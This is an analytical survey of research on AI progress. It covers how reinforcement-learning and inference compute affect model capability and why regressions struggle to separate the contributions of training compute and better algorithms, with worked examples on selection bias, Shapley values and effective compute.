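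Ord noticed that the line for RL compute is only about half as steep as the line for inference compute. A 100-fold increase in RL compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much, or twice as many tenfold increases as with inference compute. A later OpenAI chart is consistent with this estimate, showing accuracy rising from 26% to 88% across o1 and o3 as RL compute grew 10,000-fold. Ord combined the estimate with older work on trading training compute for inference compute, and concluded that RL compute would have to grow a million-fold to match the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

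That last figure is the product of several rough estimates, and even the 10,000 is based on a few data points from one company. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) adds that better methods can make the line steeper. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the final recipe improved more than twice as fast with compute as GRPO, a standard RL method. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient when it was a small part of the training cost.

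Scaling up RL improved models with little extra compute while RL was a small part of training. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. Once RL uses as much as pretraining, increasing it tenfold multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggests that Grok 4 had reached this point by July 2025. Outsiders don't know when OpenAI reached it. Ord assumed that RL for o3 took much less compute than pretraining, while Redwood Research guessed that it took about as much as GPT-4's pretraining.

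### Do recent gains depend on costly answers?

Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025) that most of the improvement in reasoning models comes from longer answers, which users have to pay for with every question. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was the model Anthropic had started from. He drew a line through the newer model's scores at different answer lengths and measured how far the older model fell below it. That gap is the gain from RL at equal answer length, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

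| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (contest maths) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (contest maths) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longest answers on MATH used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's. Ord took his data from Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which estimated that early reasoning models gained as much on such benchmarks as they would have from roughly ten times the pretraining compute. By Ord's account, Epoch's researchers credited about half of the improvement to RL and half to longer reasoning. They measured RL's share with the new model's reasoning switched off, but the model still wrote about twice as much as the old one.

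Ord's method is better on this point, but it covers only one pair of models. The percentages are also less meaningful than they look, because RL taught the model to make good use of long reasoning. The gain from longer answers therefore comes from RL and inference compute together, as Ord accepts. His numbers do show that users could not have had most of the improvement without paying for longer answers.

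Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* points out that a model may use more tokens because it is doing a longer task, just as a person takes longer to write a program than a single function. The post therefore counts a gain as inference scaling only if the model's cost rises relative to what a human would charge for the same task. It used invented data to illustrate the argument, but measurements soon followed.

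In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord used a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows with the budget allowed per task. He divided the budget by the time horizon to get an hourly cost. For GPT-5, this was about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, which is as much as a human software engineer costs. He called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, but warned that METR had only estimated the prices of the OpenAI models.

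In a 2026 analysis of METR's data, Redwood Research used the cost of individual tasks instead and reached the opposite conclusion. When frontier models succeeded on tasks near their time horizon, they cost about 3% as much as a human, and this share had not risen as the models improved. With spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the time horizon still doubled about every three months, nearly as fast as with no cap.

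The two results differ because Ord divided a budget that has to cover long tasks by a much shorter time horizon. A model's time horizon depends partly on its successes on tasks much longer than the horizon itself, so the budget Ord divided by a horizon of 1.6 hours has to cover a four-hour task, for example. GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, while reaching a horizon in that range with Ord's method takes a budget of more than $10.

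Redwood Research has the better evidence on METR's tasks. Its main figures count only successful attempts, which may cost less than failed ones, but including failures did not produce an upward trend. It measured cost in dollars rather than operations, and because computing gets cheaper, a steady cost relative to humans is compatible with some growth in compute for the same task. This evidence does not overturn Ord's result for maths and science, where answers to the same questions grew much longer.

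Even there, the high cost may be temporary. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score, at roughly a third of the cost.

### The speed-up of 2024

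Capability scores began to rise faster around the time these changes arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of maths benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted the following months. Three of the four measures had sped up, and for those three the best predictions came from fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

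WeirdML showed no speed-up. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and developers have not aimed recent RL at that kind of work. But the data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real speed-up could have gone unnoticed.

As of September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the ECI frontier was rising by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. But it counted every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so the comparison is largely between an earlier period and a later one. The difference therefore includes the effects of anything else that improved in the later period, such as training data.

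The date of the change is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put it at April 2024 for the ECI, five months before OpenAI released the first o1 models, and at October 2024 for METR's time horizon. A LessWrong post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, fitted METR's data in a similar way and got early 2024. Repeating the fit many times with some points left out gave dates mostly in the first months of 2024, but some as early as the start of 2023. One commenter suggested that Anthropic had already used RL on checkable tasks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June 2024 and was unusually good at programming. Another suggested cleaner training data.

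A more exact date for the bend in the trend would still not show what caused it. The new models combined heavier RL, longer reasoning and more inference compute, and any of these could have bent the trend when it did. To separate their effects, a laboratory would have to start from one pretrained model, vary the amount of RL and the length of the answers independently, and test every combination. Outsiders cannot do this with released models.

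OpenAI's best ECI score rose from 129.1 with GPT-4o in August 2024 to 136.6 with o1-mini in September and 142.7 with o1 in December. Anthropic's best score jumped later, from 134.3 in October 2024 to 141.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. This difference in timing is some evidence against causes that would have affected every company at once, such as a quirk in how the index joins old and new benchmarks. But it cannot separate the effects of long reasoning from those of heavier RL, because each company introduced both in the same models.

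Anthropic's best score rose by 2.6 points in the five months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then by 18 points in the ten months to June 2026. Individual scores are uncertain by two or three points, but a change that large is unlikely to be noise. The arrival of long reasoning cannot explain a faster rise that began months later, but more RL, better data or larger models could.

The three measures that sped up are also less independent than they seem. All of them lean towards maths and programming, where programs can check answers and developers have concentrated their RL. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on measuring AI, warns that the ECI and METR's time horizon may share a measurement flaw, in which case their agreement would not confirm that progress in general had sped up.

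If growth sped up because RL compute was catching up with pretraining compute, it should slow again once RL takes a large share of the budget. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* describes the catch-up as a one-time gain worth less than a year of progress, and *METR time horizons now 10x/year* forecast the slowdown for 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not appeared in the ECI by June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, compared with 162.0 on Epoch AI's straight line.

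## Why the correlation does not show how much compute contributed

Models trained with more compute have usually performed better, but developers changed many other things as they added compute, so the correlation reflects the combined effects of all these changes.

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect of a change as the difference in expected results between a training recipe with the change and the same recipe without it. To measure how much the extra compute contributed to Llama 3.1-405B's performance, for example, we would need to know how well the model would have performed if Meta had used only GPT-3's compute and kept everything else the same. Meta never trained that model. GPT-3 is a poor substitute because Meta had four more years of research and different data to draw on.

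### What raises both compute and performance

Many of the causes change together over time. Each year chips get cheaper, investors provide more money, researchers find better algorithms and developers collect better data. Money buys compute and also pays for researchers and training data. Skilled developers get more out of the same chips, and their record helps them raise money for more chips. Better algorithms and data improve performance at a given level of compute and affect how much compute a developer thinks is worth buying. Researchers also use compute to run experiments that lead to better algorithms.

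A confounder is a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. König and colleagues give calendar time as their main example. Newer families of models need much less compute to reach a given benchmark score. Better network designs could explain this, but so could the newer models' training data, which resemble the benchmarks more closely. In 2024, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt tried to correct for this difference in data by giving the models in their sample extra training on material relevant to the test. König and colleagues point out that the scores then measure how well the models adapt to the test rather than how capable pretraining made them.

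Skill is just as hard to account for. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. After they allowed for compute, release period and developer, large differences remained among the main developers' models, with a model at the 90th percentile using compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Errors in the compute estimates may explain some of that gap, but unrecorded influences could also explain much of it.

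Researchers can adjust for a confounder only if they can observe it, and developers often keep their data mixtures and even their parameter counts secret. Anyone who makes a causal claim from released models must therefore assume exchangeability, meaning that the high-compute and low-compute models would have performed equally well on average if developers had trained them with the same compute. Researchers cannot test that assumption with data on released models alone.

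### Two trends that rise together

Suppose capability rises by 10 points a year while compute grows fivefold a year, or by 0.7 powers of ten. A researcher might fit this regression:

capability = a × log₁₀(compute) + b × year + constant

If compute followed its trend exactly, each year would add 0.7a + b points. The data would determine that this sum is 10, but not the values of a and b. They would fit equally well if each tenfold increase in compute added 14.3 points and everything else added none, if compute added none and everything else added 10 points a year, or with any combination in between. More years of the same data would not narrow this range.

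*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) plots OpenAI's total research and training compute and its models' time horizons from 2018 to 2025. Both are roughly straight lines on a logarithmic scale, with nearly the same slope. Any two steadily rising lines are strongly correlated, whether or not one causes the other.

When the data cover many companies, compute and time are less tightly linked, so a regression can estimate their separate effects. Those estimates depend heavily on unusual models, such as recent ones trained with little compute. Some small recent models were distilled from larger ones, and their listed training compute excludes the compute used to train the larger model. Many of the models are also not independent. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, 770 models from the main source, a public leaderboard, derive from 211 base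 models. A fine-tuned copy has almost the same compute as its base model, so it adds little information about the effect of compute.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known regression of this kind in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, using about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. They acknowledge that training runs grew larger as algorithms improved, which makes the two contributions hard to separate. They therefore used publication date as a proxy for the quality of a model's methods. In their formula, the value of each parameter and token grows exponentially over time, at a constant rate that is the same for all developers.

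### When developers choose compute to suit their methods

Developers in the same year do not have equally good methods, and they usually know something about their own before they decide how much compute to use. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, worked out how this could mislead the regression. The note simplifies the loss formula by assuming an enormous network and a floor of zero, so that only the data matter. Slightly rearranged, the model is

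L = B / (D × e^(g × (Y − Y₀)) × e^ε)^β.

L is the loss, D the number of training tokens, Y the year and Y₀ the starting year. B and β are constants, and g is the yearly rate at which methods improve. The new term, ε, measures how much better or worse a developer's methods are than the average for that year. The regression has no data on ε. If ε is correlated with D, the regression attributes part of the effect of good methods to the amount of data, or the reverse.

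An invented example shows how large the error can be. Developer A always uses ten times as much data as developer B. Both triple their data every year, and better methods make each token as useful as 1.5 tokens were the year before.

| A's methods compared with B's | Effect the regression attributes to ten times the data | Apparent yearly gain from methods |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | 10-fold | 1.5-fold |
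| Twice as good | 20-fold | 1.06-fold |
| Half as good | 5-fold | 2.9-fold |

If A's methods are twice as good as B's, A's lead is as large as 20 times the data would give, but the regression includes only the tenfold difference in data, so it overestimates the value of data. If we apply that estimate to the yearly tripling of data, the extra data seem to explain nearly all of the improvement over time, and methods almost none. If A's methods are worse than B's, the regression underestimates the value of data and too much of the improvement is attributed to methods.

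Whitfill proves that the bias has this sign in general, under mild conditions and as long as the correlation is not too strongly negative. Whitfill also simulated the bias using the dataset sizes and years in the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, with the true rate of progress set at 45% a year and 1,000 simulations for each level of correlation between methods and data. The regression gave 16.5% a year when the correlation was +0.5 and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much methods are assumed to vary between developers, and Whitfill warns against taking their exact size too seriously.

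Nobody knows whether the correlation between scale and the quality of a developer's methods is positive or negative. It would be positive if the companies with the largest datasets also had the best engineers, and negative if companies with a clear lead in methods saw less need to scale up. OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-number generation of GPT, but according to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. By then OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning could improve a model with little compute, so better methods may have led it to use less. Including such models in a regression makes compute look less important than it is.

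Whitfill also roughly estimates the actual bias. Controlled experiments, including Epoch AI's refit of the Chinchilla formula, give a β of about 0.37, while the 2024 regression gives about 0.04. The regression calculates the rate of progress by dividing the yearly fall in loss by β, so a β nine times too small would overstate progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this very much a first pass, since the two estimates could differ for many reasons besides selection. Ho and colleagues attribute the low β to the scale of the models in their data.

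The floor is another likely reason for the gap between 0.37 and 0.04. The 0.37 describes only the part of the loss above a floor, while the preferred formula of Ho and colleagues has no floor. Kaplan and colleagues also left out the floor, and they got a data exponent of 0.095 from controlled experiments, where selection played no part. Leaving it out could therefore explain much of the gap. Ho and colleagues report that adding a floor hardly changed their estimated rate of progress, which is another reason not to simply divide that rate by nine. The simulation is good evidence that selection could seriously distort the estimates, but the ninefold figure is weak evidence that it did.

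### Compute that pays for experiments

Before the final training run, researchers use compute to test ideas at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. The final run then uses the methods that worked. Compute therefore affects a model's performance directly, through the size of the final run, and indirectly, through the methods that experiments uncover. A regression that holds methods constant leaves out the indirect effect.

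Most spending on research and development compute goes to experiments and other preparation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' total spending on this compute with the estimated cost of the final runs for their released models.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
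| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The figures for Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese companies, use spending disclosed when they went public. OpenAI's total is less certain. Epoch AI relied on press reports that the company spent $3 billion on training compute and another $1 billion on research compute, with the $1 billion being one year's portion of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research cost $2 billion and the total $5 billion. For all three companies, the shares measure spending rather than operations. Chips often sit idle between experiments, so final runs probably make up a larger share of operations than of spending.

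Whitfill and colleagues offer a simple model of the indirect effect, borrowed from the economics of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of the methods and E is the compute spent on experiments. The constant λ sets how strongly extra experiments speed up progress, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. (This β is unrelated to the exponent in the loss formula.) Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. That rate can stay constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so methods end up growing λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If experimental and training compute grow at the same rate, then

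total effect of compute = direct effect × (1 + λ/β).

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that methods improve about 3.5-fold a year. If experimental compute has grown fivefold a year, about as fast as frontier training compute, λ/β is 0.78, and the total effect is nearly 1.8 times the direct effect. This calculation credits all progress in methods to compute, because the model assumes that experiments are limited by compute and not by the number of researchers. In an extended version that includes both compute and researchers, part of the extra term is due to researchers.

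The indirect effect also reaches other companies. Methods spread through publications, rumours and distillation, so a company can benefit from experiments that a competitor paid for. Denain and Wu note that MiniMax, by Anthropic's account, extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. They suggest that such borrowing may be why MiniMax spends a larger share on final runs, though Z.ai does not fit the pattern. If one company's experiments help everyone, comparing companies in the same year will miss the benefit, and a regression will attribute it to the passage of time.

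Many experiments are far smaller than the final run, so the indirect effect depends more on a company's total compute than on the size of its largest model. A limit on the largest runs would still allow much of this research. But some improvements look modest in small experiments and show their full value only in large ones.

### When compute and methods depend on each other

Even if we knew exactly what every combination of compute and methods would have achieved, we still could not determine how much each contributed. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory replaces an old method with a new one and also greatly increases its compute.

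| | Small compute | Large compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 10 | 20 |
| New method | 15 | 60 |

The score rises from 10 to 60, a gain of 50 points. If we add the compute first, it adds 10 points, and the new method then adds 40. If we change the method first, the new method adds only 5 points, and the compute then adds 45. Compute accounts for 10 or 45 of the 50 points, depending on the order. Neither order is more correct, because most of the gain requires both the new method and the large compute.

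The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages over all possible orders. Here it gives compute (10 + 45)/2 = 27.5 points and the new method 22.5. The general formula, as given in *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models* (2024), is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of factors, and the sum runs over every set S of factors that excludes i. The term v(S) is the score when only the factors in S have changed, so the last bracket is how much the score changes when factor i changes too. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. With two factors, each of the two orders has a weight of one half.

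The 27.5 points credited to compute are an average and do not predict the result of any experiment. With compute alone, the laboratory would have gained 10 points, and without the extra compute it would have lost 45. Separately, the two changes add 10 and 5 points. The other 35 points require both changes, and the Shapley value splits them equally.

The split also depends on how many causes we count. Suppose the new method consists of a new algorithm and new data, and the 35 joint points require both as well as the compute. If we count the algorithm and the data separately, each of the three factors gets a third of those points. Compute's share then falls from 27.5 to 21.7 points, even though the four scores in the table have not changed.

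Usually only two of the four scores are available, those for the old method with small compute and the new method with large compute. Researchers have to estimate the other two. Ho and colleagues computed Shapley values from their fitted loss formula, so any selection bias in the formula carries over to the shares.

Mertens and colleagues use the Shapley value differently, to measure how much of the variation in scores between models each factor explains. That share depends on which models are in the sample. In a sample of models trained with identical compute, compute would explain none of the variation, however strongly it affects performance. In their data, compute explains 32% of the variation among all 809 models but about 45% among those from major developers.

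Experiments show that algorithms and compute do interact. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The difference was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels, according to the paper's fitted curves. The Transformer's advantage therefore grew with scale, and it was worth much more to developers with large budgets.

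For other improvements, the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured one at a time multiply to 21.7-fold, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain at small scale. Combining separately measured gains can therefore overstate progress, although measuring only at small scale can lead to an underestimate.

Scale dependence also makes growth in compute look like progress in methods. If developers keep training the same kind of Transformer with ever more compute, its advantage over the LSTM grows without any new invention. Gundlach and colleagues considered a Transformer that sends each token through only some of its parameters. Along the historical trend in compute, its compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but its gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2-fold. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline. A regression on publication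 date could attribute this 63% annual growth to better methods, even though rising compute produced it.

The blog post *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* describes a related ambiguity. Researchers could measure progress between 2020 and 2024 by how much more compute the 2020 methods would need to match the 2024 results, or by how much less the 2024 methods would need to match the 2020 results. The two answers differ if the gain depends on scale. The post also cites work on image recognition in which the time it took for the required compute to halve varied about tenfold depending on the accuracy chosen.

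*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them. Beyond that point, a better algorithm adds nothing until compute increases, and any percentage credited to either one is a convention. Released models rarely show how close reality is to this case. Ho and colleagues used the capability scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate progress in methods, but their starting models covered too narrow a range of compute to test whether that progress depends on the amount of compute.

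### What would identify the effect

The most direct remedy is to run the missing experiments, testing old and new methods with both small and large amounts of compute. König and colleagues explain that such experiments identify a causal effect for the models tested, but only larger runs can confirm that it holds at larger scale. The Transformers in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues had at most 29 million parameters, and no laboratory is likely to train an LSTM on a frontier budget.

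A fair comparison also requires tuning the older method well. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, and they acknowledge that better training settings might narrow the gap between the two. SGD, a simple optimiser, long seemed unsuitable for Transformers, for example, until a later study found that it did nearly as well as the standard optimiser with the right settings.

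Models in the same family differ in size but hardly in method, so comparing them offers a cheaper test at larger scale. Whitfill and colleagues examined how time horizon changes with training compute in two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. After they gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope for both families on logarithmic scales explained 91% of the remaining variation. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest model with relatively little text for its size. When the researchers replaced actual compute with the amount a compute-optimal run would need to reach the same loss, the share explained rose to 95%.

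Comparing models within a family gives better evidence about compute than comparing models from different years, but this comparison covers only two families, and most of the time horizons are estimates based on other benchmarks. It also measures only the direct effect of compute. The smaller and larger models in a family share all the methods that earlier experiments produced, so the comparison cannot show how much those experiments contributed.

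To measure the indirect effect as well, researchers would need something that changes a developer's compute for reasons unrelated to its methods. Economists call this an instrument, and Whitfill suggests looking for one. A fire at a chip factory or a sudden export ban might qualify if it hit some developers and spared others with similar prospects. In the first months, the affected developers would have less compute but much the same methods, so their losses would mainly reflect the direct effect. Later they would also have run fewer experiments, so the gap between them and the spared developers would include the indirect effect too.

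Such a comparison would still understate the effect of a chip shortage, because developers who are short of chips have a strong reason to make their methods more efficient and would also learn from their competitors' discoveries. If the shortage were worldwide, there would be no unaffected developers for comparison, so researchers could not separate its effects from those of anything else that changed at the same time.

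## Estimates of how much progress came from compute and how much from better methods

To estimate compute's share of progress, researchers have to infer the results of experiments that nobody ran. Some researchers retrain old designs at small scale, while others fit formulas to the scores of released models. Their estimates of how quickly methods improve range from 1.7-fold to 60-fold a year. Much of that range arises because they measured different things.

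### Better methods in units of compute

Suppose a developer needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain score with an old method but only 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP with a new one. Dividing the first number by the second gives the new method's compute-equivalent gain, which here is 4.

Effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. Suppose a developer increases its training compute from 10^24 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP and adopts a new method that needs a quarter as much compute to do equally well. Its effective compute is now 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the amount the old method would need to match the result. Effective compute has grown 12-fold, with a factor of 3 from compute and a factor of 4 from the method. Because the factors multiply, researchers usually divide the credit in proportion to the logarithms of the factors. Compute gets log 3 / log 12, or 44%, and the method gets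 56%.

Researchers call the yearly growth in this gain software progress or, more often, algorithmic progress.

The example assumes that the gain is 4 at every budget. If an improvement is scale-dependent, its gain changes with the size of the training run, so a gain measured at one budget can be badly wrong at another. Gundlach and colleagues therefore treat the gain as a function of compute, f(C). The new method needs C/f(C) FLOP to match the old method with C FLOP.

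Distillation also fits the definition poorly. DistilBERT, a small model trained on the outputs of a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. Epoch AI points out that distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but doesn't give a developer access to higher ones. A 30-fold efficiency gain from distillation is therefore not equivalent to having 30 times the compute.

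### Image recognition from 2012 to 2022

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained image networks, mostly from existing open-source code, and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner. To match it, a network had to include the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed one forty-fourth of AlexNet's compute, so the required compute had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have made hardware only 11 times as efficient over the same period.

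This measurement is direct, but it depends on details of the training. AlexNet was within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the images. Stopping there would have reduced the measured gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. Smoothing the learning-rate schedule of the newer networks often raised their measured gain by a factor of two to four. Progress also differed between tasks. In translation, the 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 system using 61 times less compute.

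Hernandez and Brown also estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5-million-fold, because the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018 and image networks had become 25 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, training compute accounts for 80% of that growth.

They did not draw this conclusion themselves, because they thought 25 was probably too low. Their measurement starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out the progress that made AlexNet possible. Matching AlexNet's performance with earlier methods might have taken an astronomical amount of compute. They were unsure whether hardware or algorithms had contributed more.

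Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a formula to published results for 124 image models. The formula multiplies two S-curves, one for effective compute and one for effective data, and lets both inputs improve steadily over time. They estimate that better algorithms halved the required compute every nine months, with a 95% interval of 3.6 to 25.4 months.

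They used Shapley averages to divide the credit for the improvement from one well-known model to another. Algorithms received roughly 25% to 70% of the credit, compute received roughly 30% to 55%, and larger datasets accounted for the rest. Algorithms' share was highest in the early years. It was 71% for the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, and 25% from ResNeXt-101 to a later network, BiT-L.

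Erdil and Besiroglu also showed that the estimate depends heavily on the target accuracy. By their formula, the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every three weeks. An old network's accuracy levels off, so it would need enormous compute to reach a high target, if it could reach it at all. Almost any newer design looks like a huge advance at that target. AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target by 2019, which may be one reason the 2020 estimate found slower progress.

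### Language models from 2012 to 2023

In 2024, Ho and colleagues used regression to apply a similar method to language models. They measured performance by loss on two collections of Wikipedia articles and an older collection, the Penn Treebank. Since training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, they could add the yearly growth rates in the value of a parameter and the value of a token to get the growth rate of effective compute.

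"Algorithmic progress in language models" estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain each year, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Of about 90 versions of the formula tried, the ten that predicted best gave a median halving time of 7.8 months and an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. After an update to the data, Epoch AI now gives the interval as a gain of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

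If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, better methods had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Actual compute grew about a million-fold, so effective compute, which combines the two, grew about 22-billion-fold. Compute therefore accounts for 6 of about 10.3 powers of ten, or 58%. The paper, which is the source of the share Epoch AI often quotes, describes this as slightly under two-thirds.

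The same paper gives different shares when it divides the fall in perplexity between particular models.

| Models compared | Larger models and datasets | Better methods |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

These shares come from Shapley averages and depend on which two models are compared. GPT-3 was unusually large for its time, so scale's share of its performance gain is larger than it would be for a typical model. The 58% instead describes two average trends. Neither figure rests on an observed efficiency gain close to 22,000-fold, because the data include no two models that far apart. Ho and colleagues warned that their trend might not hold over many years, because some improvements might do little at small scale and others might stop helping at large scale.

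### Compute at the frontier and across 809 models

The regression that Mertens and colleagues fitted to the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models has this form:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + release period + developer + remainder

The log-odds of a score y, adjusted for lucky guesses, is ln(y/(1 − y)). Ten times the compute raises the log-odds by 0.79, which would lift a score of 50% to 69%.

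The release period captures progress that all developers share. After allowing for compute and developer, models from the last of three periods had log-odds 0.69 higher than models from the first. A tenfold increase in compute raised log-odds by 0.79, so shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by 7.5. By the same conversion, Microsoft was 61 times as efficient as small developers, and DeepSeek was 2.3 times as efficient. The 41-fold spread in efficiency within the main companies is part of the remainder, which compute, release period and developer do not explain.

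Across all the models, compute explains 32% of the variation, release period and developer together explain about 21%, and the remaining 47% is particular to each model. Yet the paper also states that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. That figure comes from splitting the scores of two models, Llama 2 70B from the first period and GPT-4.5 from the last, into the parts attributed to compute and to other factors. The share attributed to compute is 77% for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5.

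These two percentages depend on where we start counting compute. The paper's coefficients reproduce both if we start from about 10^18 FLOP. If we started from 10^22 FLOP, compute's share would be 52% for Llama 2 and 81% for GPT-4.5. The change between the two models doesn't depend on the starting point, because it cancels out.

| Source of the change from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Change in log-odds |
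|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 |
| Particular to the model | −1.3 |
| Total (the parts are rounded) | +2.5 |

Compute alone accounts for more than the whole improvement. The negative number means that GPT-4.5 was inefficient compared with OpenAI's other models, while Llama 2 70B was efficient compared with Meta's other models.

The 32% and the much higher frontier share can both be correct because they measure different things. By the paper's estimate, GPT-4.5 had about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2. Efficiency within companies varies only 41-fold, so differences in method cannot outweigh that gap. But most pairs of models in the sample are much closer in compute. If one model has three times the compute of another, a 10-fold or 40-fold difference in efficiency easily determines which scores higher.

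Better methods matter most for small models. Mertens and colleagues found that, among the main developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, from a Google model to a much smaller Nvidia model. Nvidia's smaller training run lowered the log-odds by 1.4, but progress shared across developers added 0.7 and Nvidia's own methods added 0.8. When the researchers included smaller developers, the compute needed for the same score fell about 8,000-fold.

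### How far the frontier result shows a cause

The regression is still subject to selection bias. Allowing for the developer removes some of it, but only if each company's advantage stays constant.

The estimate for GPT-4.5 is also uncertain. OpenAI has not published the model's compute, so Mertens and colleagues used numbers from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which imply about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. That is eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, a later model. If GPT-4.5 had used only as much compute as Grok 4, compute would account for 2.2 of the 2.5 points under the same coefficient, instead of 2.9.

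The paper repeats the analysis without the 16 models that rely on this website. DeepSeek-V3 becomes the best model in the last period, and compute adds 1.5 points to its log-odds compared with Llama 2. The printed scores imply a total rise of 1.8 points, but the four listed contributions add up to only 1.2, and the table gives the total as 2.5. The rerun supports a large role for compute, but its exact breakdown is unreliable.

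A more serious problem is that the effect of compute differs between large and small models. Among major developers' models with above-median compute, a tenfold increase adds only 0.47 to the log-odds. This group resembles the frontier more closely than the full sample does. With this group's coefficient, compute would account for 1.7 of the 2.5 points between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, or about two-thirds. Shared progress would be equivalent to a 51-fold increase in compute instead of a 7.5-fold one. The group has only 61 models, so these numbers are uncertain too, but they show how much the frontier result depends on using one coefficient for models of every size.

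It is also odd that all of the estimated shared progress falls between the first and second periods, and none between the second and third. Shared progress may have been uneven, or three broad periods may be too crude to measure it.

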